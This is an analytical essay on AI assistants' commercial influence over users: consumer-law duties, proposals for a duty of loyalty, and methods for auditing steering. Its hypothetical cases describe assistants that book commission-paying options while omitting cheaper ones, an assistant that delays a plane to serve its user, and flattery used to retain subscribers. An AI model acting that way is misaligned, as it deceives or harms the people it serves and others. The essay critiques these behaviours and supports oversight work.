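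FCA rules require brokers to disclose a commission that could affect their impartiality or the customer's decision. Authorised firms must also act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. This duty goes further than general consumer law and would make it harder to justify ignoring the credit union.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Federal law has banned unfair or deceptive commercial practices since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban, which covers AI without mentioning it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

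A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so the size of Dana's €300 loss is less of an obstacle here than under the AI Act. The provider would argue that Dana could have avoided the loss by comparing loans. The FTC could answer that Dana had asked the assistant to help compare them.

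The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the ban on deception to recommendations. The endorser or seller must clearly disclose any connection between them that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The 2023 version covers endorsers that only appear to be individuals or institutions, which could include an AI assistant. But the Guides do not have the force of law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception.

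In 2020 the FTC settled a similar case, which did not involve AI, with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to companies, and the site agreed to pay $350,000. Dana's provider would be in a similar position if it advertised its assistant's advice as independent. If it had made no such claim, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably assumed the advice was independent.

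Since 2010, financial law has also forbidden companies that provide consumer financial services to act abusively. Abusive conduct includes taking unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on the company to act in that person's interests. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained that the operator of a comparison tool could break this rule by steering people towards whichever product earned it the most money. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute remains in force. An enforcer would first have to show that the statute covers the provider's service.

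### State laws on chatbots

Recent state laws mostly concern companionship and safety. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, compares how California and New York define companion chatbots. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's covers only systems that remember the user between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. Both exclude customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency.

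An assistant that asked Dana each week how the divorce was going might fall within both definitions, even if its provider called it a productivity tool. If it did, the provider would have to disclose in certain circumstances that the assistant is not human, and have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. Neither law requires the provider to reveal that a lender is paying.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes much closer to regulating whoever directs the persuasion. It bars providers of these chatbots from using what a person types to decide which outside product to advertise to them or how to present it. If Dana had discussed the divorce with such a chatbot in Utah, the provider couldn't have used that conversation to choose a loan ad. The law doesn't cover general assistants that people wouldn't take for therapists, although people tell them many of the same things.

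### How free speech limits American law

The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than political speech, and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, states can require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A required disclosure such as "this lender pays us" would probably meet that test.

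A ban on using Dana's history to make truthful advertising more effective would be much harder to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont had argued partly that the pitches were too effective, but the Court held that a state may not restrict speech because it persuades. A broader privacy law might fare better, since Vermont's burdened only certain speakers and purposes. Still, the decision is a serious obstacle to any American rule aimed at personalised persuasion itself.

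Political persuasion has the strongest protection. A law that forbade a provider to have its assistant argue for a candidate would almost certainly fail, and even a duty to be balanced would be vulnerable to challenge. These predictions assume that an assistant's output is speech, which remains in doubt. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. If other courts agreed, legislators would have much more room to regulate, though the provider could still claim protection for its own choices about what the assistant should say.

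### Who would have to prove what

The provider holds most of the evidence in Dana's case. Its contracts record the commission, its instructions may show whether it favoured the lender, and its logs show which memories the assistant used. Dana sees only a sensible-looking recommendation. Regulators in all three systems can demand internal records, but they first need a reason to investigate.

| | What the provider must disclose | What it may not do | Who must prove what |
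|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The commercial intent; that the assistant is AI; automated personalisation, if the provider is a credit intermediary | Mislead by omission; use undue influence; exploit debts in a way likely to cause significant harm | The authority proves a likely effect on the average consumer's decision, and significant harm under the AI Act |
| UK | The commercial intent; the commission, if the provider is a broker and it could affect impartiality | Hide paid promotion; use undue influence | The CMA proves a likely effect on decisions, except for practices banned outright |
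| US | A connection with the lender that users wouldn't expect | Deceive; cause substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid; act abusively, if financial law applies | The FTC proves that reasonable users were likely to be misled, or proves each part of the unfairness test |

Under British credit law, if a borrower claims in court that their relationship with a lender is unfair, the lender has to prove that it is fair. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court found a car-finance relationship unfair, partly because the borrower had not been told about a commission equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. Dana's €120 might be too small to lead to the same result, but Dana would not need access to the assistant's instructions to start a claim.

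The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the basic ban on unfair and deceptive practices, while the CMA can. A provider operating in both countries therefore has more to lose in Britain from hiding the commission, even though the two countries define misleading conduct in fairly similar ways.

Disclosure would remove the easiest claims in all three systems. If the assistant had written, "This lender pays us €120 if you borrow," the provider could still have recommended the more expensive loan and left out the credit union, and an enforcer would usually have had to prove undue influence, exploitation or substantial injury. Dana might well have taken the loan anyway, since the labels in the bookshop had no clear effect on what people chose.

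## Should an assistant's provider owe its users loyalty?

Suppose a traveller called Owen asks an assistant to book him three nights in Chicago. It books a partner hotel at $180 a night, which pays the assistant's provider a 15% commission, or $81 for the stay. A better-reviewed hotel on the same street pays no commission and costs $130 a night, which would have saved Owen $150. The assistant mentions the commission in its confirmation, but not the other hotel.

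A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in another person's best interests and avoid conflicts of interest. Lawyers, doctors and many financial advisers owe this duty, and are known in law as fiduciaries. Such a duty would demand more of an assistant's provider than the disclosure that consumer law already requires.

### What loyalty demands of an adviser

In *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, Boine (2023) divides the American duty of loyalty into several rules. Fiduciaries may not let their own interests, or another party's, conflict with their duty to the client, and they may not keep any profit from such a conflict. They must also do what they honestly believe is best for the client.

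A fiduciary can break these rules without hurting anyone. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information from a client, which breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. If Owen's provider owed him the same duty, he could probably claim the $81 without proving that he would have chosen the cheaper hotel, even if he enjoyed his stay.

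Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which requires competence. An assistant that booked the wrong dates would breach this duty, whereas choosing a hotel for its commission would be disloyal. Boine illustrates the difference with the American retailer Target, which worked out that some customers were pregnant and sent them coupons for baby products. When customers found this unsettling, Target hid the coupons among others for unrelated products such as wine glasses. Nobody suffered the kind of injury a duty of care covers, but Target had used what it knew about its customers against their wishes.

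Congress is currently more interested in a duty of care than a duty of loyalty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Such a duty might do little to stop an assistant from competently booking a hotel that benefits its provider at the user's expense.

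Disclosure falls short of loyalty because the conflict remains and the user has to deal with it. Owen can't judge how much the commission mattered without seeing the hotels the assistant passed over. He may not even be watching, since people use agents to avoid approving every step. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) add in *AI loyalty* that companies required to declare conflicts will either bury the declarations in their terms of use or show them so often that people dismiss them, as they do cookie notices. The results for labels in the bookshop experiment support this doubt.

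### Information fiduciaries

The idea of applying such duties to technology companies predates AI assistants. The law professor Jack Balkin developed it into a theory of "information fiduciaries", and Balkin and Zittrain (2016), in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, asked why Google and Facebook could use people's information for their own ends when doctors and lawyers could not. They proposed that companies volunteer to become information fiduciaries. A company that did so would promise not to abuse its users' trust and to pass their data only to others bound by similar rules. In return, federal law would shield it from many state and local laws. Balkin (2016) extended the proposal to companies whose algorithms might manipulate people.

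Two years later, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill that would have made the duties compulsory for online services. But Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the theory did not suit companies like Facebook.

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. In *Symposium*, a summary of the article, they point out that only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little financial reason to put users first. They doubt that it could do so without giving up advertising based on people's behaviour, a step Balkin had not asked it to take.

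The legal scholar Andrew Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that directors must already keep their companies within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand disloyalty, just as they cannot demand that a factory pollute illegally. This answers the legal objection well but the commercial one less well, because a company that depends on advertising would still have reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as possible.

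Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook gives people access to a network, not expert advice, and doesn't need much personal data to do so. Other critics found the category too narrow. According to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, fiduciary relationships are exceptional, and many companies that exploit people's personal data have no such relationship with them. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* adds the complaints that loyalty is vague and won't scale to large platforms, and considers national regulation unlikely in the near term because of the push for deregulation.

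### From platforms to assistants

Aguirre and colleagues extended the idea from data to assistants in 2020, when Siri and Alexa were the main examples. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design puts users' interests first, minimises conflicts of interest and discloses the rest. Ideally, users could see the system's goals and adjust how it trades off price, speed and privacy. Owen could then have told his assistant to put price first, and he or an auditor could have checked that it did.

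They expected loyalty to be a selling point and suggested that an AI adviser could be more loyal than a human one because it has no salary or pride to protect. However, the company that runs the adviser has revenue to protect.

A loyal assistant could also serve its user so well that it harms other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues propose that an assistant give other people the weight its user would give them, but never less than a required minimum, and that it stay within some firm ethical limits.

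By 2026 assistants were giving the kind of personal advice that Facebook had not given. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, published that April, William Marks argues that the earlier proposal failed because platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages all three. Owen gave his assistant a task and the authority to spend his money, and told it his reasons for travelling. Unlike Facebook, the assistant needed at least some of that information to do its job.

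For Marks, whether a provider owes its users a duty depends on how it designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. The assistant's words can therefore create a duty for its provider. If it told Owen, "Leave it to me, I'll find you the best deal," a court could take that into account even if no advertisement had promised it. The provider would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system had taken on, and standard terms of service could not remove those duties. Loyalty would rule out kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance.

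Marks thinks courts can begin imposing this duty now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because agency law requires a person to control whoever acts for them, and users don't control providers in that way. They conclude that legislation or regulation is necessary. Marks relies on a broader body of law and may be right that some court will accept the argument. But providers and users could wait years for enough decisions to know when the duty applies.

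Marks's theory resolves only some of Khan and Pozen's objections. Many people pay for assistants, so users now have value as customers, but ChatGPT's cheaper plans still depend partly on advertisers.

### The Stanford proposal

The most detailed plan, published by Genasci Smith and colleagues in August 2026, would place the duty on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users. The software could not bear the duty, since it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. If Owen used a travel company's app built on another company's model, both companies could owe him loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) describes how developers, hosts and providers each control part of an agent, which makes it unclear who is responsible. The model's developer, for example, may know nothing about the hotel's commission.

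The proposal has four obligations.

| Obligation | What it would mean for Owen |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent | He learns about the commission |
| Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests | The agent can't choose the partner hotel for its commission when a better one costs $150 less |
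| Use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more | The provider can't use his trip to sell advertising or train models without asking |
| Get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions | Probably nothing for a hotel, though it would matter for moving his savings |

The second obligation goes furthest beyond current disclosure rules. The paper compares it to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops designated platforms from favouring their own products. The word "materially" leaves room for argument, since a difference of $5 would probably not count.

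They call their proposal narrow. The duty would apply only when an agent uses authority the user has delegated for a task, and only within that task. Their model is a 1974 American law on employee benefits, which makes people fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. They would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

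These limits make the plan more practical but exclude much of the persuasion that people should worry about. The brief uses a more expensive partner hotel as an example of disloyalty, yet travel is not among the sectors it proposes to regulate first. And if the assistant had only recommended the hotel and left Owen to book it, the provider could argue that he had delegated nothing.

### The AI AGENT Act

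In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the Treasury that AI agents should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, especially in finance. Later that month he released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*.

The draft would let people choose an agent to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American users. Platforms would have to admit competing agents on fair terms, and agents' providers would have to register with the FTC. In return for this access, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary prudence and keep records the user could see. It could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling at all.

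Users could not waive any of these duties. The draft is stricter here than the Stanford proposal, which would allow advertising uses with informed consent. The FTC would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

Owen would have a good case if his agent had booked through a large platform, since most people would not expect to pay more for a worse-reviewed hotel. But the rule against self-dealing refers to benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software. The $81 went to the provider, whose lawyers could argue that the software gained nothing. Adding "or its provider" would fix this. The draft also does little about an assistant that gives advice but never acts on a platform.

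Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Descriptions of it as a discussion draft, including the Stanford brief's, are out of date.

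Davis Wright Tremaine also found that the bill leaves a gap in liability. Someone might ask an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and get a much more expensive room than they expected. If the agent misunderstood "good", nobody has been disloyal, and the bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the cost.

### A duty that comes from sounding like an adviser

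In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues for a standard of care that matches what an assistant can do and how much it knows about its user. Despite its name, this standard includes loyalty and privacy as well as competence. In Erickson's view, a company takes on these responsibilities when it designs an assistant to seem human and to act as an adviser. The duty could therefore cover a hotel recommendation that Owen himself acted on, which the Stanford proposal might miss. It would fit less well if a booking form with no personality had steered him to the same hotel.

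Erickson is more lenient about conflicts of interest, and would let a provider remove a conflict, disclose it or have the assistant decline to answer, depending on how much harm the conflict might do. An assistant discussing small-business loans might have to disclose that payday lenders fund its provider, and Grok might remind users that it is unlikely to be neutral about Elon Musk. A message that opened with "This hotel pays us $81" might satisfy this standard, but the Stanford proposal would still forbid the booking.

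Erickson also treats loyalty as a principle that designers can adopt without waiting for a law. A loyal assistant would admit uncertainty, gently challenge a user's impulses and give up engagement where it harms the user. Erickson accepts that this may somewhat reduce satisfaction and revenue in the short term.

### Objections to the duty

"Best interests" can be hard to define. Owen might prefer the expensive hotel for its quiet rooms. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) raises the question of whether loyalty means obeying people or deciding what is best for them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose that designers first study the setting, then identify whom the system serves and assess those people's interests. That would help with design but would not settle every dispute. The rules on conflicts of interest need much less agreement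 about what is good for Owen, because a court can ask whether the commission influenced the choice without deciding which hotel he should prefer.

The objection is more serious when a user wants something harmful. Erickson imagines someone asking for the best vape. A loyal assistant could warn them and still answer, but refuse illegal or highly unethical requests. Warner's draft handles this badly, because an agent told to order cigarettes would have to follow the user's directions and also avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm, and the user could not waive either duty. Courts might interpret "harm" narrowly, but it would be safer for the text to allow lawful risks that informed adults choose.

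Loyalty could also make free assistants harder to fund. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push providers from behavioural advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees. Users who would not subscribe might lose access or get a worse service. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has proposed a paid option that would let companies earn money without being disloyal, but Boine notes that this fails when the person affected isn't the customer, as when a hospital buys an AI system that influences decisions about a patient. A paid option could also limit loyalty to people who can pay. But lawyers owe the same loyalty to clients they represent for free, and an assistant could still show ads beside its answers if the ads did not influence its advice.

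Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that lawsuits by users would not enforce the duty well. Owen doesn't know about the cheaper hotel, and few people would sue over $150 even if they knew they had overpaid. But if the provider did the same to a million travellers, it would collect $81 million and cost them $150 million. A regulator could pursue the whole sum if it could detect the pattern. The brief therefore recommends that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, and gives a costly partner hotel as an example. A company that profits from such bookings may be reluctant to classify them as incidents.

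Khan and Pozen also worry that the word "fiduciary" could make people comfortable with companies that are too powerful and know too much. Aguirre and colleagues give some grounds for this worry, because they count it as a benefit that people will share more with an assistant they trust. More sharing improves the advice but also gives the provider more to misuse if the law or the owner changes. Strict limits on data, like those in Warner's draft, would reduce this danger, but a loyalty label without them could increase it.

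### Changing the business instead

Khan and Pozen think many of the harms come from Facebook's business model and market dominance, so they prefer structural remedies, which change how a company earns money or how easily its users can leave. Four such remedies could apply to assistants.

| Rule | What would change for Owen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | The provider could not let its commission decide the booking | Nobody may notice a breach |
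| Ban on paid influence over answers | The hotel could not pay for the recommendation | The provider could favour a hotel or booking site it owns |
| Separate companies for advertising and the assistant | The company advising him would earn nothing from hotel ads | It could still take commissions, unless the rule covered them |
| Ban on profile-based ads | The provider could not show him the offer because it knows his employer pays | It could offer the same costly hotel to everyone |
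| Right to move the user model | He could take his preferences to another assistant | He would first need a reason to leave |

A ban on paid influence looks like the best of these for Owen's case. It removes the provider's reason to prefer the expensive hotel, and an inspector could look for payments in contracts and accounts without judging which hotel suited him. But it must cover commissions as well as advertising fees, or hotels would switch to commissions. A total ban on commissions would also remove a source of funding for many comparison services. The law could instead allow a flat fee per booking that is the same for every hotel, so that the provider gained nothing by steering Owen to a particular one.

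Separating the companies would go further than the separate software that OpenAI describes, because the assistant's managers would no longer have advertising targets to meet. Separation would also be the most disruptive remedy, and the assistant company would need another source of income. A ban on profile-based ads would hardly affect the hotel booking. The ban would protect people whose user models show that they are rich, tired or easy to persuade, but only if the law treated a paid recommendation as an ad.

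None of these bans would cover everything that a duty of loyalty would. A provider with no advertisers could still flatter users to keep them subscribing, or send Owen to its own booking site. Banning known conflicts and using the duty for the rest would cover more than either would alone. The bans would also make the duty easier to enforce, because regulators would have fewer hidden motives to look for.

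The right to move a user model relies on competition instead. An assistant that has learned over two years that Owen needs quiet rooms and hates early flights is hard to replace, so its provider can treat him somewhat worse without losing him. Warner's draft would help a little, though perhaps not by design. Its definition of online services includes AI, so Owen could use a rival's agent to collect his saved memories from any large assistant. But the draft gives agents no more access than users have, so the agent couldn't collect anything the provider had inferred about Owen and never shown him.

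## How can outsiders check whose interests an assistant serves?

A duty of loyalty or a ban on commissions would help travellers like Owen only if someone could find out when a provider broke it. Owen couldn't, because he saw one hotel and none of the alternatives. Users who already suspect steering can do little more to confirm it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) described widespread speculation among users who thought they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's replies, weeks before OpenAI began showing ads. They may well have been wrong, but they couldn't have checked from what was on their screens.

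### Why one conversation proves little

An assistant may recommend a partner hotel today and a different one tomorrow purely by chance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, notes that a single query may return five brands or fifteen. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the three replies differed in whether they called any product the best.

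Small changes in wording matter even more. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of brands that assistants recommended. When a question was repeated word for word, 50% to 61% of all the brands in the two sets appeared in both. After a cosmetic change, such as "top" for "best", the overlap was 29%. So if two friends ask for "a good hotel" and "a nice hotel" and get different answers, the difference alone doesn't show that the assistant is steering them.

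A difference may also come from the user model. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), the same team added a line about who was asking, such as a solo founder or a vice-president at a large company. The overlap fell from 42–51% to 22–35%. The team's employer has a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers, but the finding is plausible, and some of the difference was probably good advice. Likewise, an assistant might choose an expensive hotel for Owen because the hotel pays commission or because the user model includes his need for quiet.

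Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between what a system does with a commercial intervention and what it would have done without one. Users never see what it would have done without the intervention. For example, an agent that searches one booking site and ignores another can miss the best hotel before it starts comparing options. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, notes that only the user and the provider see a chat, whereas researchers can use public profiles to gather what a social network shows.

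### A paired audit, step by step

An audit can recreate the missing comparison with test accounts. Suppose a regulator suspects that an assistant steers well-paid travellers towards partner hotels.

1. The auditors write down the outcome before they start. For example, they count a reply if its first choice is a partner hotel even though a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel on the same street has rooms. Without this step, they could examine twenty hotel chains and report whichever looked worst, and at 5% significance one innocent chain in twenty will look suspicious.
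2. They create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect. Both travellers have the same age, city, budget and needs, but one has mentioned a well-paid job in earlier chats. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used this design on TikTok, pairing accounts for 16- and 17-year-olds with accounts for 20- and 21-year-olds to see whether age changed the ads.
3. They check that the assistant has stored the difference. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI browser assistants, asked the assistants directly what they knew about the user and ran control sessions without the planted traits. If the memory never formed, a finding of "no difference" means nothing.
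4. They send both accounts the same words at the same time from the same place. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites evidence that a provider's updates can change a model's behaviour considerably, and earlier work on the separate effects of language and network location.
5. They repeat the test with fresh accounts, because an assistant with a memory may answer the second request in the light of the first.
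6. Someone who doesn't know which account is which records the outcomes.

To test the effect of sponsorship instead, the auditors would keep the accounts identical and change only whether the hotel pays. Outsiders usually can't do this on a live service, although a cooperating hotel could join and leave the partner programme in randomly chosen weeks. *TourMart* (2026) describes a paired audit of whether AI travel agents steer users towards options that earn commission. The audit also screens for refusals, invalid output and repetitive templates, which auditors could otherwise mistake for steering.

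A test can find a clear difference in an assistant's answers without showing what caused it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside tests cannot in general establish what inside a system produced a slant, which might come from training, a hidden instruction or an adjustment made as the model writes. This limit matters less under consumer law, where an authority can often win a case by showing a likely effect on people's decisions.

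### How many conversations it takes

The auditors have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The number of conversations needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups of accounts, is then roughly

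*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the assistant recommends the partner hotel in the two arms, and the factor 7.85 comes from the two error rates. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80. For a rise from 20% to 27%, it gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0049, or about 570.

| Difference to detect | Conversations per arm | Total |
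|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | about 80 | 160 |
| 48.6% to 64.1% (the gap between poorer and richer customers in the flight experiments) | about 160 | 320 |
| 20% to 27% | about 570 | 1,140 |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 | 13,000 |

A small audit can therefore catch crude steering but offers little reassurance when it finds none. With 80 conversations per arm, auditors would detect a rise from 20% to 27% only about 18% of the time. If they found 20% in both arms, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 12 percentage points. On a million stays like Owen's, at an $81 commission each, a 7-point rise would bring the provider an extra $5.7 million.

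The formula also treats every conversation as independent. Answers to eighty questions about Chicago are weak evidence about Lisbon, so the auditors should spread their requests over many cities and allow for similarities within each one. *TourMart* allows for such similarities by shuffling whole scenarios in one of its tests. It also uses McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs whose members got different results. Suppose that in 22 of 100 pairs only the well-paid traveller got the partner hotel, and in 8 only the other traveller did. If the job made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time.

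A regulator without privileged access could manage 1,140 short conversations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 1,536 responses, but they used logged-out sessions with no history. Testing the assistant's model of its user may need 1,140 accounts with believable histories, which would take far more work, and a provider might detect and block them. The developer interface (API) is easy to query with software, but it is a poor substitute for the website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent ChatGPT's website and its API the same question moments apart, the two shared on average only 12% of the web domains they displayed.

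Such a regulator would do best to look for large effects in areas where mistakes do the most harm, such as lending, and use its findings as grounds for demanding records. Real users could also donate their chats, which are more realistic than invented ones. But donors are not randomly assigned to anything, so their chats are better for finding suspicious patterns than for proving what caused them.

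### What outsiders have measured

Data leaving an assistant's website is the easiest to check, because it passes through the tester's own browser. For the Spanish study, researchers at IMDEA asked nine assistants health questions in May 2026, varying the cookie settings, the account type and whether they shared the chat. Rijo reports that they found 124 outside domains belonging to 44 organisations, 34 of which they classed as advertising or tracking services. Most of the websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots. The researchers counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's trackers as outside services even when the same company owned the assistant.

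IMDEA Networks Institute's *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) warned that some chats had such weak access controls that anyone with the link could read them.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites, including health, legal and education services. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked such content, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. The team recorded what the trackers' code did in the browser and found that much of this leakage was inadvertent, because trackers routinely read a web page's title and chatbot sites put a summary of the conversation there.

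These studies show that information left the page, but not that anyone used it to choose an ad or alter advice. A browser test also can't detect what a provider sends from its own servers.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examines ads sent to AI agents by servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call outside tools such as shopping searches. In November 2026, 579 of 101,363 open server addresses (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 servers returned ads in response to test queries.

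Advertising on these servers is rare but poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of their links hid the final destination. Repeating a query returned almost the same ads, and adding an intention to buy changed them substantially, but the labelling stayed the same in both cases. The count doesn't reflect how popular each server is, and it leaves out 159,724 addresses that required credentials. Pouryousef and colleagues examined only what the servers returned, so they don't know how often an assistant passed an ad or its label on to a user.

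Outsiders can also search the finished reply for advertising. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on replies into which LLMs had inserted ads, then had newer LLMs write subtler ads. The best detector still found about 99% of these, while a random forest, a simpler model that could run on an ordinary phone, found 43%.

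If hidden ads were rare, even the best detector would mostly raise false alarms. Its published scores imply about ten false alarms in 4,316 clean replies. At that rate, if one in 1,000 real replies contained an ad, only about three in ten flagged replies would contain one. Researchers also had to invent the ads, because no public collection of real ones exists. Detectors that look for promotional text also can't detect when an assistant leaves out a cheaper hotel.

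In an outside audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, Emma Lurie and others found that ChatGPT's visible ads appeared below the reply and separate from its text. The finding supports OpenAI's promise about where ads appear, but it can't show whether commercial interests affected the reply.

### Labels that software can read

Dzhingarov wants paid articles to carry a label in the page's code, so that an assistant summarising them can preserve it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose similar labels for agents. Each ad would carry a sponsored flag, the advertiser's name, the reason for its selection, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The user's app could then show these details regardless of what the model wrote.

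Labelling paid recommendations is worth doing, but it depends on sellers and server operators telling the truth, which they may have good reason not to do. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured ones that the platform endorsed. An honest seller could therefore lose business to one that hid a payment, so the rule would need fines and spot checks. Inspectors could compare each label with the commission codes in its link. Labels also can't reveal a bias that the provider trained into the model. In the bookshop experiment, labels had no clear effect on what people chose, so machine-readable ones may be more useful to auditors, who could count paid recommendations across millions of replies.

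### What the provider's records would add

Inside access can answer questions that outsiders can only approach statistically.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Whether the provider told the assistant to favour partners | Slants from training |
| Ranking logs | Which hotels the system considered, and why the cheaper one dropped out | Whether the assistant's wording then favoured one |
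| Payment records | Who paid, how much and for what | Whether the payment changed a reply |
| The provider's own experiments | How much a change raised sales, and among which users | Effects that nobody measured |

The records are most useful together. If a contract promises 15% and the ranking software uses that 15% to score hotels, the auditors have an explanation that test conversations could not give them. Qiu and Mei note that outsiders usually can't get the ranking scores.

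Records of experiments may be the most revealing, because they show what the provider knew. They might show that the provider tested two ways of describing a loan, found that one worked mainly on people in debt, and kept using that one. A large provider could also turn sponsorship off for a random sample of conversations and quickly detect a 2-point difference, since the 13,000 conversations needed would be a tiny part of its traffic.

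*Seamless Deception* (2026) argues that auditors should get a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because tests through an API leave gaps. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* suggests comparing the live service with a reference model. Both would help distinguish the model's own leanings from later adjustments. But weights contain no contracts or ranking rules, so they would be a poor starting point for investigating commissions.

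Records are useful only if the provider has kept them and can't alter them without detection. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the British data protection regulator has asked companies about tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, and about summaries of what an agent did and whose data it used. The answers will inform the regulator's guidance and a statutory code.

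### Auditors, privacy and trade secrets

A company that gives researchers access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become awkward. Belli, who helped found Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ad targeting in 2021. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring its platforms, in 2024. OpenAI will have less choice under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits and access to data for researchers.

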